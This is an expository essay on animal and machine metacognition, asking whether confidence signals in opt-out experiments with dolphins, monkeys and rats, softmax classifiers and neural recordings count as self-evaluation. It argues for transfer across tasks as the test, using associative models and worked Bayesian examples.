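# Transfer across tasks as the test of whether a confidence signal is self-evaluation

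## Confidence signals, opt-out tasks and the demand for a further test

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) gives the example of a student who skips the exam questions she is unsure of and returns to them after answering the others. Unlike people, animals can't put such self-assessments into words, so researchers who want to know whether a dolphin or a monkey evaluates its own judgements look for a *confidence signal*. This is a response, or a quantity inside the system, that varies with how likely the system's answer is to be right. Other researchers now look for such signals in language models.

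Confidence signals are common. The dispute is over when they amount to self-evaluation, because a simple learned rule can often produce the same behaviour. One proposed test, transfer, is to train a system to signal uncertainty on one task and then check whether the signal still tracks its errors on a different task.

### The opt-out task

In the usual animal experiment, the animal has a problem to solve, called the *primary task*, such as judging whether a display is dense or sparse. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, name two features that these experiments share. The trials range from easy to very hard, so that the animal will sometimes struggle, and the animal can decline a trial by making an extra response. This *opt-out response* earns a small sure reward, or at least spares the animal a penalty.

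The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995. Its only animal subject was a bottlenose dolphin named Natua, who heard a tone and chose between two paddles. On half the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz and the "High" paddle was correct. On the other half it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and the "Low" paddle was correct. Natua earned fish for right answers and usually got a timeout for wrong ones. Once Natua had learned the task, the experimenters added a third paddle, which earned no food directly but replaced the current trial with an easy one, a tone of 1,200 Hz.

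Natua answered "Low" to clearly low tones, and "High" both to the 2,100 Hz tone and to tones just below it. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, put the threshold between the two responses at about 2,080 Hz. The dolphin was close to guessing around that pitch, and he used the third paddle mainly there. He hardly touched it for the lowest tones, used it more as the pitch rose, and used it most near 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the 2,100 Hz tone. People who took the same test in the 1995 study behaved almost the same way.

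He also hesitated near threshold, where he slowed down, wavered and waggled his head. On easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. Observers who did not know the pitch of each tone rated these behaviours, and their ratings followed the same curve as his use of the third paddle. Smith, Jackson and Church see this as something like a symptom of the dolphin's uncertainty. Hampton, more cautiously, argues that an animal with no ready answer will be slow whether or not it registers that it has none, and that it may then learn to press the third paddle whenever it finds itself hesitating.

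Later experiments often add a comparison between forced and freely chosen trials. In Hampton's 2001 memory study, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out in a test. On some trials, they could accept or decline the test at the end of the delay, before it appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less attractive one. On the other trials, they had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had accepted than on those they had to take. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* used a similar design for a harder kind of memory, with forced tests on a third of the trials and a free choice on the rest.

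Researchers usually look for two signs in such data. One is selective declining, meaning that the animal opts out more often as the trials get harder. Before the main test in the study of memory for order, the monkeys had to show a 30% difference in declining between the easiest and hardest conditions of another task, judging the length of arcs. The other sign is an accuracy gap, meaning that the animal does better on chosen trials than on forced ones. A monkey that declined at random would do no better on the tests it accepted than on forced ones, so a gap indicates that its choices carry some information about whether it is going to be right.

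### Why the usual signs come cheap

These results do not show where that information comes from. Suppose Natua had learned only to press the third paddle for tones in a band just under 2,100 Hz. He would decline the hard trials and keep the easy ones. On forced trials he would have to answer the hard tones as well and would do worse, so the accuracy gap would also appear. A *stimulus-bound rule* like this links particular stimuli to a response and does not apply to new stimuli. Smith, Jackson and Church doubt that any known auditory system could treat so narrow a band of pitch as a separate class. But formal models of associative learning reproduce many opt-out results, and Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, concluded from such modelling that the prevailing standards for documenting metacognition were inadequate.

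The two signs of metacognition are also easy to produce without rote learning. An ordinary image classifier that sorts displays into dense and sparse typically ends with a softmax, a formula that turns a list of raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to one. The number for option i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the options, and the larger of the two numbers can be read as the classifier's confidence. In a simple example, a third of the displays get a confidence of 0.95, a third get 0.75 and a third get 0.55, and the classifier is right on 95%, 75% and 55% of them respectively. If it has to answer everything, it scores 75%. One extra line of code can compare each confidence with 0.6 and decline the display if the confidence is lower. The classifier then shows both signs, because it opts out of all the hardest displays and none of the others, and its accuracy on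 the rest rises to 85%.

If that is enough, self-evaluation is nearly everywhere. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) raise this worry in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, which deals with higher-order theories of consciousness. These theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents that state. On a simple reading, they point out, a representation of a representation is "rather trivial and ubiquitous". Suppose one network turns an input x into y, and a second turns y into z. Then z represents y, which represents x. But the two networks could equally be described as one longer network that turns x into z, and z would be one more representation of the input. Kanai and colleagues also find softmax confidence so simple to compute that it is "unclear whether confidence counts as a meta-representation".

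Their concern is consciousness, where a loose definition would count an absurd number of machines as conscious. A loose definition of self-evaluation would do less harm, but it would cover a spam filter, and the term would no longer distinguish systems that evaluate themselves from systems that merely sort things. Not everyone objects to a broad usage. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming allowed that some computers may have a form of metacognition. His example was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson calculated a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer.

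*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) raises a related difficulty for language models. A model that assigns lower confidence to questions that look hard may become more reliable in practice, but the adjustment need not reflect self-knowledge, because many outsiders could make it just by reading the questions.

### What a signal can be about

Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, describe *first-order* representations as those about features of the external world. "It is raining" is a first-order thought. In an opt-out task, first-order representations are about the stimulus, the task and the likely reward. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that first-order estimates of risk explain the animals' behaviour better than metacognition does. On their account, an animal can register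 that answering is not worth the risk without thinking about its own mind.

A *metarepresentation* is a representation of another representation, such as a memory or a belief. Proust (2019) gives the example of someone who represents herself as believing "I solved this problem". A metarepresentation can also be about someone else's belief, as when you think that your neighbour believes it is raining. A state is *self-directed* if it is about the system's own states or performance, and not only about the world. The thought "I misjudge distances in the dark" is self-directed, although it is not about a particular belief or memory.

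Researchers disagree about what metacognition requires. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes two views. On the first, metacognition is declarative and requires metarepresentations of one's own knowledge and beliefs. The second accepts a procedural kind that requires only feelings of confidence or uncertainty, which an animal can have without a concept of a mind.

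Hampton instead distinguishes between kinds of evidence a system can use. A *public cue* is one that an outsider could also observe, such as the pitch of a tone or a long hesitation, while a *private cue* is available only to the system. Suppose a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. You would judge by your training and by what six-year-olds tend to ask, and your friend could make the same prediction about you. But if a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. Both judgements count as metacognition on Hampton's broad definition, but only the second uses a private cue, and the two signs in opt-out data do not distinguish between them.

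### The transfer criterion

Under the proposed remedy, a confidence signal counts as self-evaluation only if a system that learned to use it on some primary tasks also uses it appropriately on primary tasks it was not trained on. A *transfer test* checks for this, ideally from the first trials of the new task, because an animal that needs a few hundred trials may just be learning a second stimulus-bound rule.

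Hampton describes such a test for the dolphin, Natua. The whole problem would move up in pitch, with the High tone at 3,100 Hz and the Low tones running from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. If Natua had learned a general response to difficulty, he should go on declining the hard trials in the new range. If he had learned to avoid particular pitches, he would have to find out by trial and error which of the new ones to avoid.

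Psychologists also use this kind of test outside metacognition, wherever an animal might have grasped something abstract or might only have memorised examples. The standard case is the judgement of same and different. A monkey that picks a red square after seeing a red square could be following the concept *same*, or it could have learned what to do with red squares. Repeating the red square won't show which, so experimenters use stimuli that the monkey has never seen. In *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013) went further and changed the kind of choice the rule applied to. They trained two monkeys to choose whichever object they had not chosen on the previous trial, until the monkeys were over 90% correct. They then switched the rule from objects to locations, which made the features that had mattered before irrelevant.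 Both monkeys carried the rule over within the first session.

Such successes are not guaranteed. Falcone and colleagues list monkeys that failed to carry a matching rule from sight to hearing or from colour to form, and a capuchin that could solve a trap puzzle until someone turned the trap upside down. They count the uncertainty response among the successes because rhesus monkeys have used it on new tasks, but they say it may transfer well because it does not require a grasp of complex relations. If so, success on a transfer test shows that the monkey's rule is not tied to the old stimuli, but not that the rule is sophisticated.

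People who appeal to the transfer criterion can mean quite different things by it. The most modest claim is that transfer is evidence for metacognition. Hampton uses transfer this way, arguing that when a response carries over at once to new stimuli, one can safely conclude that the old stimuli were not controlling it. Other explanations may still be possible. In one experiment, monkeys bet on their own answers and carried the betting over from a perceptual task to a memory task. But slow answers were probably more often wrong in both tasks, so a monkey that bet low after every slow answer would have passed. Failure to transfer is also weak evidence against metacognition, since an animal may evaluate itself well and still be confused by an unfamiliar task.

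The claim that transfer is necessary for metacognition is much stronger than the claim that transfer is evidence of it. A monkey might have a private signal that tracks its visual errors but has no connection to its memory. If transfer is only evidence, the monkey's failure on a memory task leaves open whether it evaluates its own vision, but if transfer is necessary, the failure shows that it has no metacognition at all. One could defend that conclusion by holding, for instance, that brains that monitor themselves at all always do so across several abilities. Generality would then reliably accompany self-evaluation without being part of it.

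The strongest claim is that generality is part of what metacognition is. A tempting comparison is with sameness, which can hold between any two things, so a monkey that responds correctly to forty drilled pairs of pictures and to nothing else lacks the concept entirely rather than having a limited version of it. On this view, a confidence signal confined to one task is likewise not metacognition, even if brain recordings clearly show a circuit devoted to confidence.

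Answering the worry about triviality requires one of the two stronger claims. A dolphin's mechanism is hidden, and transfer can help to reveal it. With a softmax classifier, we can already see how the confidence is computed, and the open question is whether a number computed that way counts as self-evaluation. More evidence will not answer that question. Requiring generality would, but that requirement needs its own argument, because the comparison with sameness is not obviously fair. An animal that can judge only its own eyesight still seems to be judging something about itself.

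## Ruling out learned links to particular stimuli

One argument for transfer needs no theory of what metacognition is, because it works by elimination. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, reasons that a monkey relying on features of the old display would lose the basis for its choices once the display changed. If it goes on choosing well, it is probably using cues that the tasks share. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

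1. A stimulus-bound rule can produce the whole opt-out pattern, including both selective declining and the accuracy gap.
2. Such a rule does not apply to stimuli that the animal has never met.
3. On the first trials of a new task, the animal has had no chance to learn another rule of the same kind.
4. So if it declines the right trials from the start, its choices must rest on something that the old and new tasks have in common.

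Many researchers once doubted the first premise. In 1999 Inman and Shettleworth argued that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate whether or not it could decline a trial. According to Crystal and Foote, a difference in accuracy between those two conditions then became part of the standard test for metacognition. Formal models later showed that this difference is easy to produce without metacognition.

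### Models that opt out without judging themselves

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, assume that perception is noisy and that an animal makes whichever response brings the most reward given what it perceives. They call this the behavioural economic model, and they fitted it to an experiment by Foote and Crystal in which rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. One response was correct for noises under 4 seconds and another for longer ones. A right answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing, while opting out always earned three.

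In the model, a noise of t seconds produces a percept x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean ln t and standard deviation σ. The rat cannot tell from x alone whether the noise was short or long, but some percepts come mostly from short noises and others mostly from long ones. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a short noise lies behind x:

P(short | x) = P(short) × P(x | short) / P(x)

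If a right answer earns an amount A, the expected payoff for answering "short" is

Q(short, x) = P(short | x) × A

and the payoff for "long" has the same form. The sure option pays A/2 whatever the percept. To predict what the rat does after a noise of a given length, the model averages its choices over all the percepts that the noise might produce.

So far the model rat would never opt out, because one of its two answers always has at least an even chance of being right and so is worth at least A/2. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore add risk aversion, which many animals show when they choose between fixed and variable amounts of food. They replace A with A^c, where c is less than 1, so that six pellets are worth less than twice as much as three. With this change, the sure option can be worth more than either answer.

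They first set σ to 0.38 to match the rats' accuracy on forced trials, then set c to 0.46 to match how often the rats declined. With that value, half the food is worth 0.5^0.46, or about 73%, of the full reward. The model rat therefore declines whenever its more likely answer has less than about a 73% chance of being right.

The fitted model showed both signs of metacognition. It opted out too rarely at the easiest durations, at either end of the range. It was more accurate on trials it chose to take at every duration, whereas the rats were more accurate on such trials only at the hardest durations. Jozefowiez and colleagues note the irony that a model with no metacognition shows better "metacognition" than the rats.

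The model fit memory tasks like the one in Hampton's 2001 study less well. Jozefowiez and colleagues treat the fading memory of the picture as a percept whose noise grows with the delay D, so that σ = d₀ + kD, where d₀ is the noise with no delay and k is the rate at which it grows. The model opted out when a percept fell within a fixed band, and as the noise grew, more percepts landed outside the band on either side. As the delay lengthened, the simulated animal opted out more at first and then less, whereas real monkeys only opted out more.

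Jozefowiez and colleagues repaired the model by letting the payoffs depend on the elapsed time as well as the percept. The band then widens with the delay, and the model shows both signs again. One could object that the monkeys had only 100 trials with the new set of delays, too few to learn a separate band for each. They reply that the monkeys had already trained extensively with two delays and could have extrapolated from those.

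J. David Smith's group had reached a similar result in 2008 with simulations that use response strengths instead of payoffs. As Crystal and Foote explain the model, the tendency to answer "short" is strongest for the shortest noise and fades exponentially as the percept moves away from it. The tendency to answer "long" fades in the same way from the longest noise. Each answer has strength exp(−s × d), where d is the percept's distance from that answer's end of the range and s sets how quickly the tendency fades. Declining has earned the same reward every time, so its strength is a constant, h. The simulation selects the response with the greatest strength.

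For example, let the durations run from level 1 to level 71, with s = 0.1 and h = 0.11. Declining is then the strongest response when the percept is more than 22 levels from both ends (between about levels 23 and 49). With noisy perception, this is enough to reproduce the selective declining and the accuracy gap that researchers saw in rats.

Another version of the model ties the strength of an answer to the animal's past errors. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, fitted it to about 3,000 trials from a macaque that sorted displays into sparse and dense. The monkey got no food for declining and just moved on to the next trial. The model's predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average. The fitted values were 0.101 for the rate at which an answer's strength fades with errors and 0.108 for the strength of declining. If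 errors are counted in per cent, these values mean the animal declines wherever its error rate has been above about 22%.

### What a good fit can show

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church fitted that model to show how little the fit proves. They complain that colleagues treat a successful associative model as a refutation of metacognition, and that reviewers have recommended rejecting papers on that basis. So they describe a rival model in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty and places two confidence criteria on the density scale, declining trials that fall between them. This model also has two adjustable numbers, so the associative model is no simpler on that count.

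Jozefowiez and colleagues argued that Occam's razor comes close to ruling out metacognition, since their model does without it. They also complained that nobody had offered a computable model of metacognition to compare with theirs. The two-criterion model partly answers that complaint, but it makes the problem with the data clearer. In both models, the animal declines trials whose percepts fall in a band in the middle of the scale. The animal behaves much the same in that task whether the band's edges are "confidence criteria" or the points where one response strength overtakes another.

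Hiding the consequences of each trial can separate the accounts without changing the task. Smith and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which two monkeys judged density in blocks of trials and got feedback only at the end of each block, with all the rewards first and then all the penalties, so they could not easily work out which answers had led to which outcomes. One monkey still declined to answer adaptively, and his choices did not follow his record of success. He declined equally often at two levels of density even though, when he did answer, he was right 95% of the time at one and 24% at the other.

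A model in which declining tracks past reward does not easily explain this. Crystal and Foote reply that the monkey was biased towards answering "dense", which had shifted his whole pattern of responses along the scale, and that an associative model could include such a bias. The model would need an extra adjustment, because his declining had shifted slightly further than his other answers. The result counts against the simplest associative model, but it comes from one monkey, and a slightly more complicated model could still explain it.

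### Two rules that agree until the task changes

A made-up example shows what a new task can add. Suppose that an animal judges whether displays are sparse or dense, on a scale where the boundary is 50. Each display produces a percept m, which equals the true density plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. The animal answers "dense" if m is above 50 and "sparse" if it is below. If all densities are about equally common, the chance that the answer is right is

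Φ(|m − 50| / 10)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. A percept of exactly 50 gives an even chance. A percept of 60 gives 0.84, and a percept of 70 gives 0.98.

The animal could follow either of two rules for opting out. Under Rule A, it declines whenever m lies in a band it has learned by trial and error, from about 43 to 57. Under Rule B, it declines whenever its chance of being right is below 0.75. Since Φ(0.674) is 0.75, this happens when m is within 6.74 of the boundary, or between 43.3 and 56.7. If the learned band has exactly those edges, the two rules produce the same choice on every trial.

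Both rules also produce the two usual signs. If percepts are spread evenly between 20 and 80, an animal using either rule declines about 22% of the trials and gets 94% of the rest right, compared with 87% if it has to answer every trial. The accuracy gap appears even among physically identical displays. When the true density is 55, the animal is right on 69% of forced trials and 78% of the trials it accepts, because it keeps the trials where noise sometimes pushes m well clear of the boundary, usually on the correct side. Rule A does this without any estimate of the animal's accuracy.

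Suppose the experimenter then switches to tones, which the animal must sort into low and high at a boundary of 2,000 Hz. The noise in its perception of pitch has a standard deviation of 50 Hz.

| Percept | Chance of being right | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density 46 | 0.66 | Decline | Decline |
| Density 62 | 0.88 | Answer | Answer |
| Tone of 2,020 Hz | 0.66 | Does not apply | Decline |
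| Tone of 2,060 Hz | 0.88 | Does not apply | Answer |

Rule A's band is a range of densities, so the rule doesn't apply to tones, which have no density. An animal with only Rule A would have to ignore the opt-out response, use it at random or start learning again. Rule B still applies, and an animal using it would decline tones it perceives as between about 1,966 and 2,034 Hz.

But an animal can use Rule B on the tones only if it can estimate its chance of being right. In this example, it has to register where the new boundary lies, how noisy its hearing is, and roughly how common the different tones are, since the formula assumes that they are about equally common. The cut-off of 0.75 makes sense only while the rewards stay the same. If the reward for declining were much smaller than before, the animal should be willing to answer at a lower chance of being right.

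An animal could follow Rule B and still do badly on a new task if it misjudged the noise in its hearing. If it assumed noise of 10 Hz, it would decline only tones within 7 Hz of the boundary and would accept trials on which it had a 55% chance of being right. If it assumed noise of 200 Hz, it would decline even some tones more than 130 Hz from the boundary, which it would get right over 99% of the time.

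The noise can also change without a change of task. If the displays became blurred and the noise doubled to 20, an animal using Rule A would decline only about 26% of displays at the boundary, down from 50%, because more percepts would land outside its fixed band. An animal using Rule B that registered the extra noise would widen the band and still decline half of them. Jozefowiez and colleagues' first model of memory failed for much the same reason as Rule A.

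Vision researchers similarly ask whether people combine probabilities and payoffs as Bayesian decision theory prescribes or have only learned to give the same responses. Maloney and Mamassian (2009) also propose transfer as the test in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*.

### What an animal could be going by

An animal that does not use Rule A does not necessarily use Rule B. Hampton sets out four criteria for a test of metacognition, but they leave the mechanism open because an animal following either rule would meet them. The animal must show a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency, and its performance must vary. It must also show a secondary behaviour, such as declining, from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or control. Finally, the experimenter must check that the two behaviours are correlated.

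To get at the mechanism, Hampton considers four things that might control the secondary behaviour, each of which calls for a different check:

- **Cues in the environment.** Certain tones, similar-looking pictures or long delays may have gone with errors in the past. The check is to change them and see whether the animal still chooses well.
- **The animal's own behaviour.** The cue may be the animal's own wavering, as in Hampton's account of Natua. The experimenter can offer the choice before the test appears, so that there is nothing yet to waver over.
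- **Competition between responses.** If an animal has no strong inclination to answer, it may press the decline key simply because nothing else comes first. Offering the choice before or after the test, instead of alongside it, removes the competition.
- **Introspection.** The animal may respond to its own uncertainty or to the weakness of its memory. Hampton thinks one can probably establish this only by excluding everything else.

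A transfer test mainly checks for reliance on environmental cues, and an experiment can rule out one alternative explanation but not another. Foote and Crystal's rats had to accept or decline a duration test before the response levers were available, which rules out direct competition between responses. But the experiment did not test them with new stimuli, so the rats may have learned which durations to avoid.

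Besides testing for transfer, an experimenter can rule out environmental cues by designing a task in which no particular stimulus predicts an error. Hampton discusses a study in which monkeys saw lists of four shapes and then could either judge whether a test shape had been on the list or decline to answer. They remembered the first and last shapes best and declined more often when the test shape came from the middle. The experimenters had assigned 101 shapes to the four positions at random, so the monkeys could not tell a test shape's position from its appearance.

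Smith and colleagues make a similar case for an experiment in which monkeys judged whether two displays had the same density. The experimenters mixed pairs from several density levels, so the difficulty of a trial depended on the relation between the displays, not on how dense either one was. The monkeys' pattern of answers correlated at 0.98 with that of people who took the same test.

Hampton's distinction between public cues, which an outsider could also use, and private cues does not match the distinction between Rule A and Rule B. An outsider can see that a display has a density of 55, but not that the animal perceived it as 68 on this trial. Rule A uses the percept, so it can do better than someone who sees only the display. In that sense even a stimulus-bound rule uses private information, but the information is about the display, and the rule contains no estimate of how well the animal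 is doing. Wavering is also hard to classify as public or private. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* notes that anyone can see the movement, while the animal's own sense of making it is private.

Showing that an animal learned to decline also leaves open whether the response is introspective. Hampton sees no reason why an animal could not learn to decline when its memory is weak, just as it learns to decline when a light comes on. The response would then be both learned and introspective. Some associative theorists would call the weak memory a stimulus too. Smith and colleagues accept that all stimuli are in some sense internal, but they object that this usage blurs the difference between avoiding a particular display and responding to the dimness of a memory. Calling a weak memory a stimulus also changes the argument for transfer. The second premise holds only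 for stimuli that belong to the old task, so it would be false of a rule tied to weak memories, which would apply to any memory task.

### How much a transfer test excludes

Transfer tests need some care, because learned responses spread to similar stimuli. An animal trained to decline tones near 2,100 Hz may decline some at 2,200 Hz without any general sense of difficulty. Jozefowiez and colleagues say their model can explain transfer between tasks that use the same stimulus dimension, and between different dimensions to the extent that animals generalise from one to the other. They admit that it may not easily explain how monkeys that learn to bet on their own answers in a perceptual task transfer this to a memory task, where such spreading is implausible. A transfer test is therefore more informative when the old and new stimuli have less in common.

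The third premise is harder to defend. An animal cannot choose well on a new task it doesn't know how to do, so experimenters often teach the new primary task first and add the opt-out response afterwards. Brown trained monkeys this way on each new perceptual discrimination. The training lets an animal learn where the boundary is and how reliable its perception is, as Rule B requires, but it also gives the animal a history of rewards with the new stimuli.

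Crystal and Foote argue that an associative model can explain this transfer from the animal's training history alone. Suppose an animal has learned to judge both density and pitch but has had the opt-out response only with density. Its tendency to answer "high" or "low" is already strong for easy tones and weak for hard ones. Because declining has earned rewards before, the animal also has a slight tendency to decline, which is the same for every stimulus. When the opt-out response first appears with the tones, the tendency to decline is stronger than the tendency to answer only when the tone is hard. The animal therefore declines the hard tones from the first trial, although it has never learned which tones to decline.

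They reach a similar conclusion about two other designs. If the new test only adds delays left out of the original training, memory strength at those delays lies on a curve that the animal's earlier experience already supports. If the new task is completely unfamiliar, neither answer has much strength, so the animal tends to decline throughout. An animal that recognised its own ignorance would also decline often at first, so that result would not distinguish the accounts.

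This is a serious objection to treating transfer as proof of metacognition, but it does not undermine the conclusion of the eliminative argument. Crystal and Foote agree that a transfer test is well suited to excluding a link between particular stimuli and the decline response. The constant tendency in their model involves no such link. It carries over because it is the same in both tasks, and it produces sensible choices because in both tasks the animal is less inclined to answer when the animal is more likely to be wrong. So their model relies on something the tasks share.

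Past experience can also weaken the third premise. Laboratory monkeys often take part in many experiments, and a monkey that has already opted out of judgements about pitch may have learned a rule for tones. Its success would then come from two separate rules, each tied to particular stimuli. Brown thinks an animal is unlikely to switch spontaneously and rapidly from one kind of cue to another in unfamiliar circumstances. That seems reasonable if the task is new to the animal, but it is a judgement about likelihood, and the experimenter has to know the animal's history to make it.

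In a recent review, Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain how animals behave in these experiments. Even if that is correct, it does not show that the animals use metacognition, because, as Jozefowiez and colleagues point out, when one model without metacognition fails, another may succeed.

If an animal declines the right trials from the start of a new task, and has no earlier experience of opting out with those stimuli, its choices there do not depend on cues found only in the old task. Transfer from a density task to a pitch task rules out a learned response to a particular range of densities, and further transfer to a memory task rules out cues found only in displays and tones. A cue present in all three tasks could still explain the choices, such as how slowly the animal answers.

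## Requiring one scale of confidence for every task

The second argument for transfer is about units. Rule A, the learned band of densities, was no use for tones. Restating it as a distance from the boundary, such as 7 units, wouldn't help, because a gap of 7 Hz may be much harder to hear than 7 units of density are to see. Memory strength has no obvious equivalent in either unit.

A signal that carries over to other tasks therefore has to be in units that don't depend on the stimulus. This is *generality of source*, meaning that many different primary tasks can produce the same signal. Rule B used such a signal, the animal's chance of being right, so it could apply one cut-off to both displays and tones.

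Once the density and the pitch are removed, the signal seems to reflect a fact about the animal, namely how likely it is to be right. If so, a signal on a scale that serves every task is a form of self-evaluation. This inference is harder to defend than the point about units.

### Confidence as the probability of being correct

The obvious candidate for a shared unit is the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Let z be the true state of the display (sparse or dense), d the animal's choice and e its evidence. Its confidence in answer k is

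P(z = k | d = k, e)

or the probability that k is the true state, given that the animal chose k on this evidence. Displays, tones and memories all yield a number between 0 and 1. The number is the animal's own estimate, so it can be wrong. An animal that gives 0.9 to trials on which it is right 70% of the time is overconfident, but it is still using the shared scale.

Certainty about a feature of the world is a different quantity. Suppose someone steering a boat at night wants to know the direction of a buoy. Its light seems to come from 10° to the right of the bow, with a standard deviation of 2°, and its bell from 20°, with a standard deviation of 4°. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, which gives 12° with a standard deviation of about 1.8°. To compute this, the person's brain needs separate certainties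 for sight and hearing at the same time, both in degrees.

Confidence applies once she commits to an answer. If a rock lies at 10° and she decides that the buoy is to the right of it, her confidence should be about 0.87. If the rock lies at 12°, her confidence should be 0.5, even though she is equally certain about the buoy's direction in both cases.

Confidence also leaves out much of what a person believes. Someone choosing among four answers has a probability for each, but only the chosen answer's probability matters for a bet on that answer. The other three matter again if new evidence arrives and she can change her mind.

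This quantity looks self-directed because it depends on a choice. *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* (Kepecs and Mainen, 2012) describes confidence judgements as self-assessments of the quality of a subject's knowledge. Suppose an animal's evidence puts the chance that a display is sparse at 0.9, but its paw slips and it presses "dense". Its certainty about the display stays the same, but its confidence in its response should be 0.1. To get that figure, the animal has to take into account which response it made as well as the evidence from the display.

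Slips are unusual, though. When the choice follows from the evidence, it adds no information, and the formula reduces to P(z = k | e). The probability that the answer "sparse" is correct is then the probability that the display is sparse, so a system can have the right number without representing it as an evaluation of its own answer.

### Rat neurons that track confidence in two senses

Confidence could be computed from activity in any brain area that has information about the stimulus. With a complicated enough calculation, one could extract visual confidence even from the retina, so a definition of a confidence signal that allowed any calculation would cover nearly everything. One remedy is to count only activity from which a simple weighted sum recovers confidence.

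Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that a neural signal of confidence should come from a statistical computation and predict behaviour that depends on confidence. They say that to support metacognition, the signal must also be abstract, meaning that it appears whatever the source of the information and guides more than one behaviour. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, while rats made choices based on either smells or sounds.

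The rats showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. In this kind of task, the reward for a correct choice arrives after an unpredictable delay, and the rat can give up at any time. Waiting brings a reward only if the choice was correct, so a rat that can tell its correct choices from its errors should wait longer after the correct ones. Lak, Costa and colleagues had already linked the orbitofrontal cortex to this behaviour in *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*. When they inactivated it, rats became worse at matching their waiting to their confidence but could still tell odours apart.

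A neuron that tracks the probability of being correct should show a distinctive pattern. In the earlier density task, with a boundary at 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for the noise, average confidence works out as follows:

| True density | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55 (hard) | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 65 (easy) | 0.89 | 0.66 |

As the displays get easier, confidence rises for correct answers but falls for errors, because an error on an easy display usually comes from a percept that only just crossed the boundary. A neuron that tracked only the difficulty of the display would respond the same way to correct answers and errors.

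Masset and colleagues found that single neurons encoded statistical confidence whether the rat had used smell or hearing. The activity of these neurons predicted how long the rat would wait on a given trial and how it would adjust its choices from one trial to the next. Masset and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex represents confidence in a way consistent with a metacognitive process.

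The same cells responded to confidence whichever sense the task used, which is direct evidence that the signal has a general source. The rats already knew both tasks, so this was not a test of transfer.

### An error signal that carries over in people

Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025), in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks*, looked for a shared signal by training a classifier on brain activity from one task and applying it to another. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 21 people. Participants first quickly judged which of two squares contained more dots, and the researchers did not mention confidence until this task was over. Participants then judged, without time pressure, whether the second of two tones was higher or lower than the first, and rated their confidence in each answer.

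The classifier was trained to tell errors from correct answers in the visual task, using activity between 250 and 350 milliseconds after the response. Without further training, it also told them apart better than chance in the tone task, using activity from about 460 to 625 milliseconds after the response. The more the activity after a tone judgement resembled the activity after a visual error, according to the classifier, the less confident people tended to be, even among answers they thought were probably right.

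A difference in speed does not explain this result. Errors were slightly faster than correct answers in the visual task (0.43 against 0.46 seconds) but much slower in the auditory task (1.27 against 0.99 seconds). A classifier that relied on speed in the visual task would therefore have reversed errors and correct answers in the auditory task. Activity carried over between the tasks when it was timed from the response but not when it was timed from the stimulus, which fits a signal about the response better than one about the stimulus.

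The signal was weak in some respects. The classifier succeeded mainly by recognising correct answers to the tones and did not reliably identify errors. The signal's link with confidence was not significant when the analysis included only answers that were actually correct. Both tasks offered only two options, and Davidson and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of response.

Other recent studies have recorded confidence signals without testing how general they are. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded from the parietal cortex of monkeys judging the motion of dots. Shortly before a monkey reported its choice, neurons that support the accumulation of evidence carried information about whether the choice was correct. Because the experiment used only one visual task, it cannot show whether these neurons would also carry this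 information when a monkey judges sounds.

### Expected reward is on a shared scale too

Animals need a shared scale for reasons unrelated to self-evaluation. An animal choosing between eating and sleeping must compare them somehow. In *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016) note that decision theory has always relied on such a scale, utility, and that researchers have studied its role in the brain far more than that of a common scale for probabilities. Animals that expect more food from one bush than from another are estimating something about the bushes, not about themselves.

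The neurons in the rat recordings may similarly be tracking expected reward. If every correct choice earns the same reward, expected reward is the probability of being correct multiplied by a constant, so it would show the same pattern as confidence in the table above. A neuron that tracked expected reward would respond alike to smells and sounds, and its activity would predict how long the rat waited.

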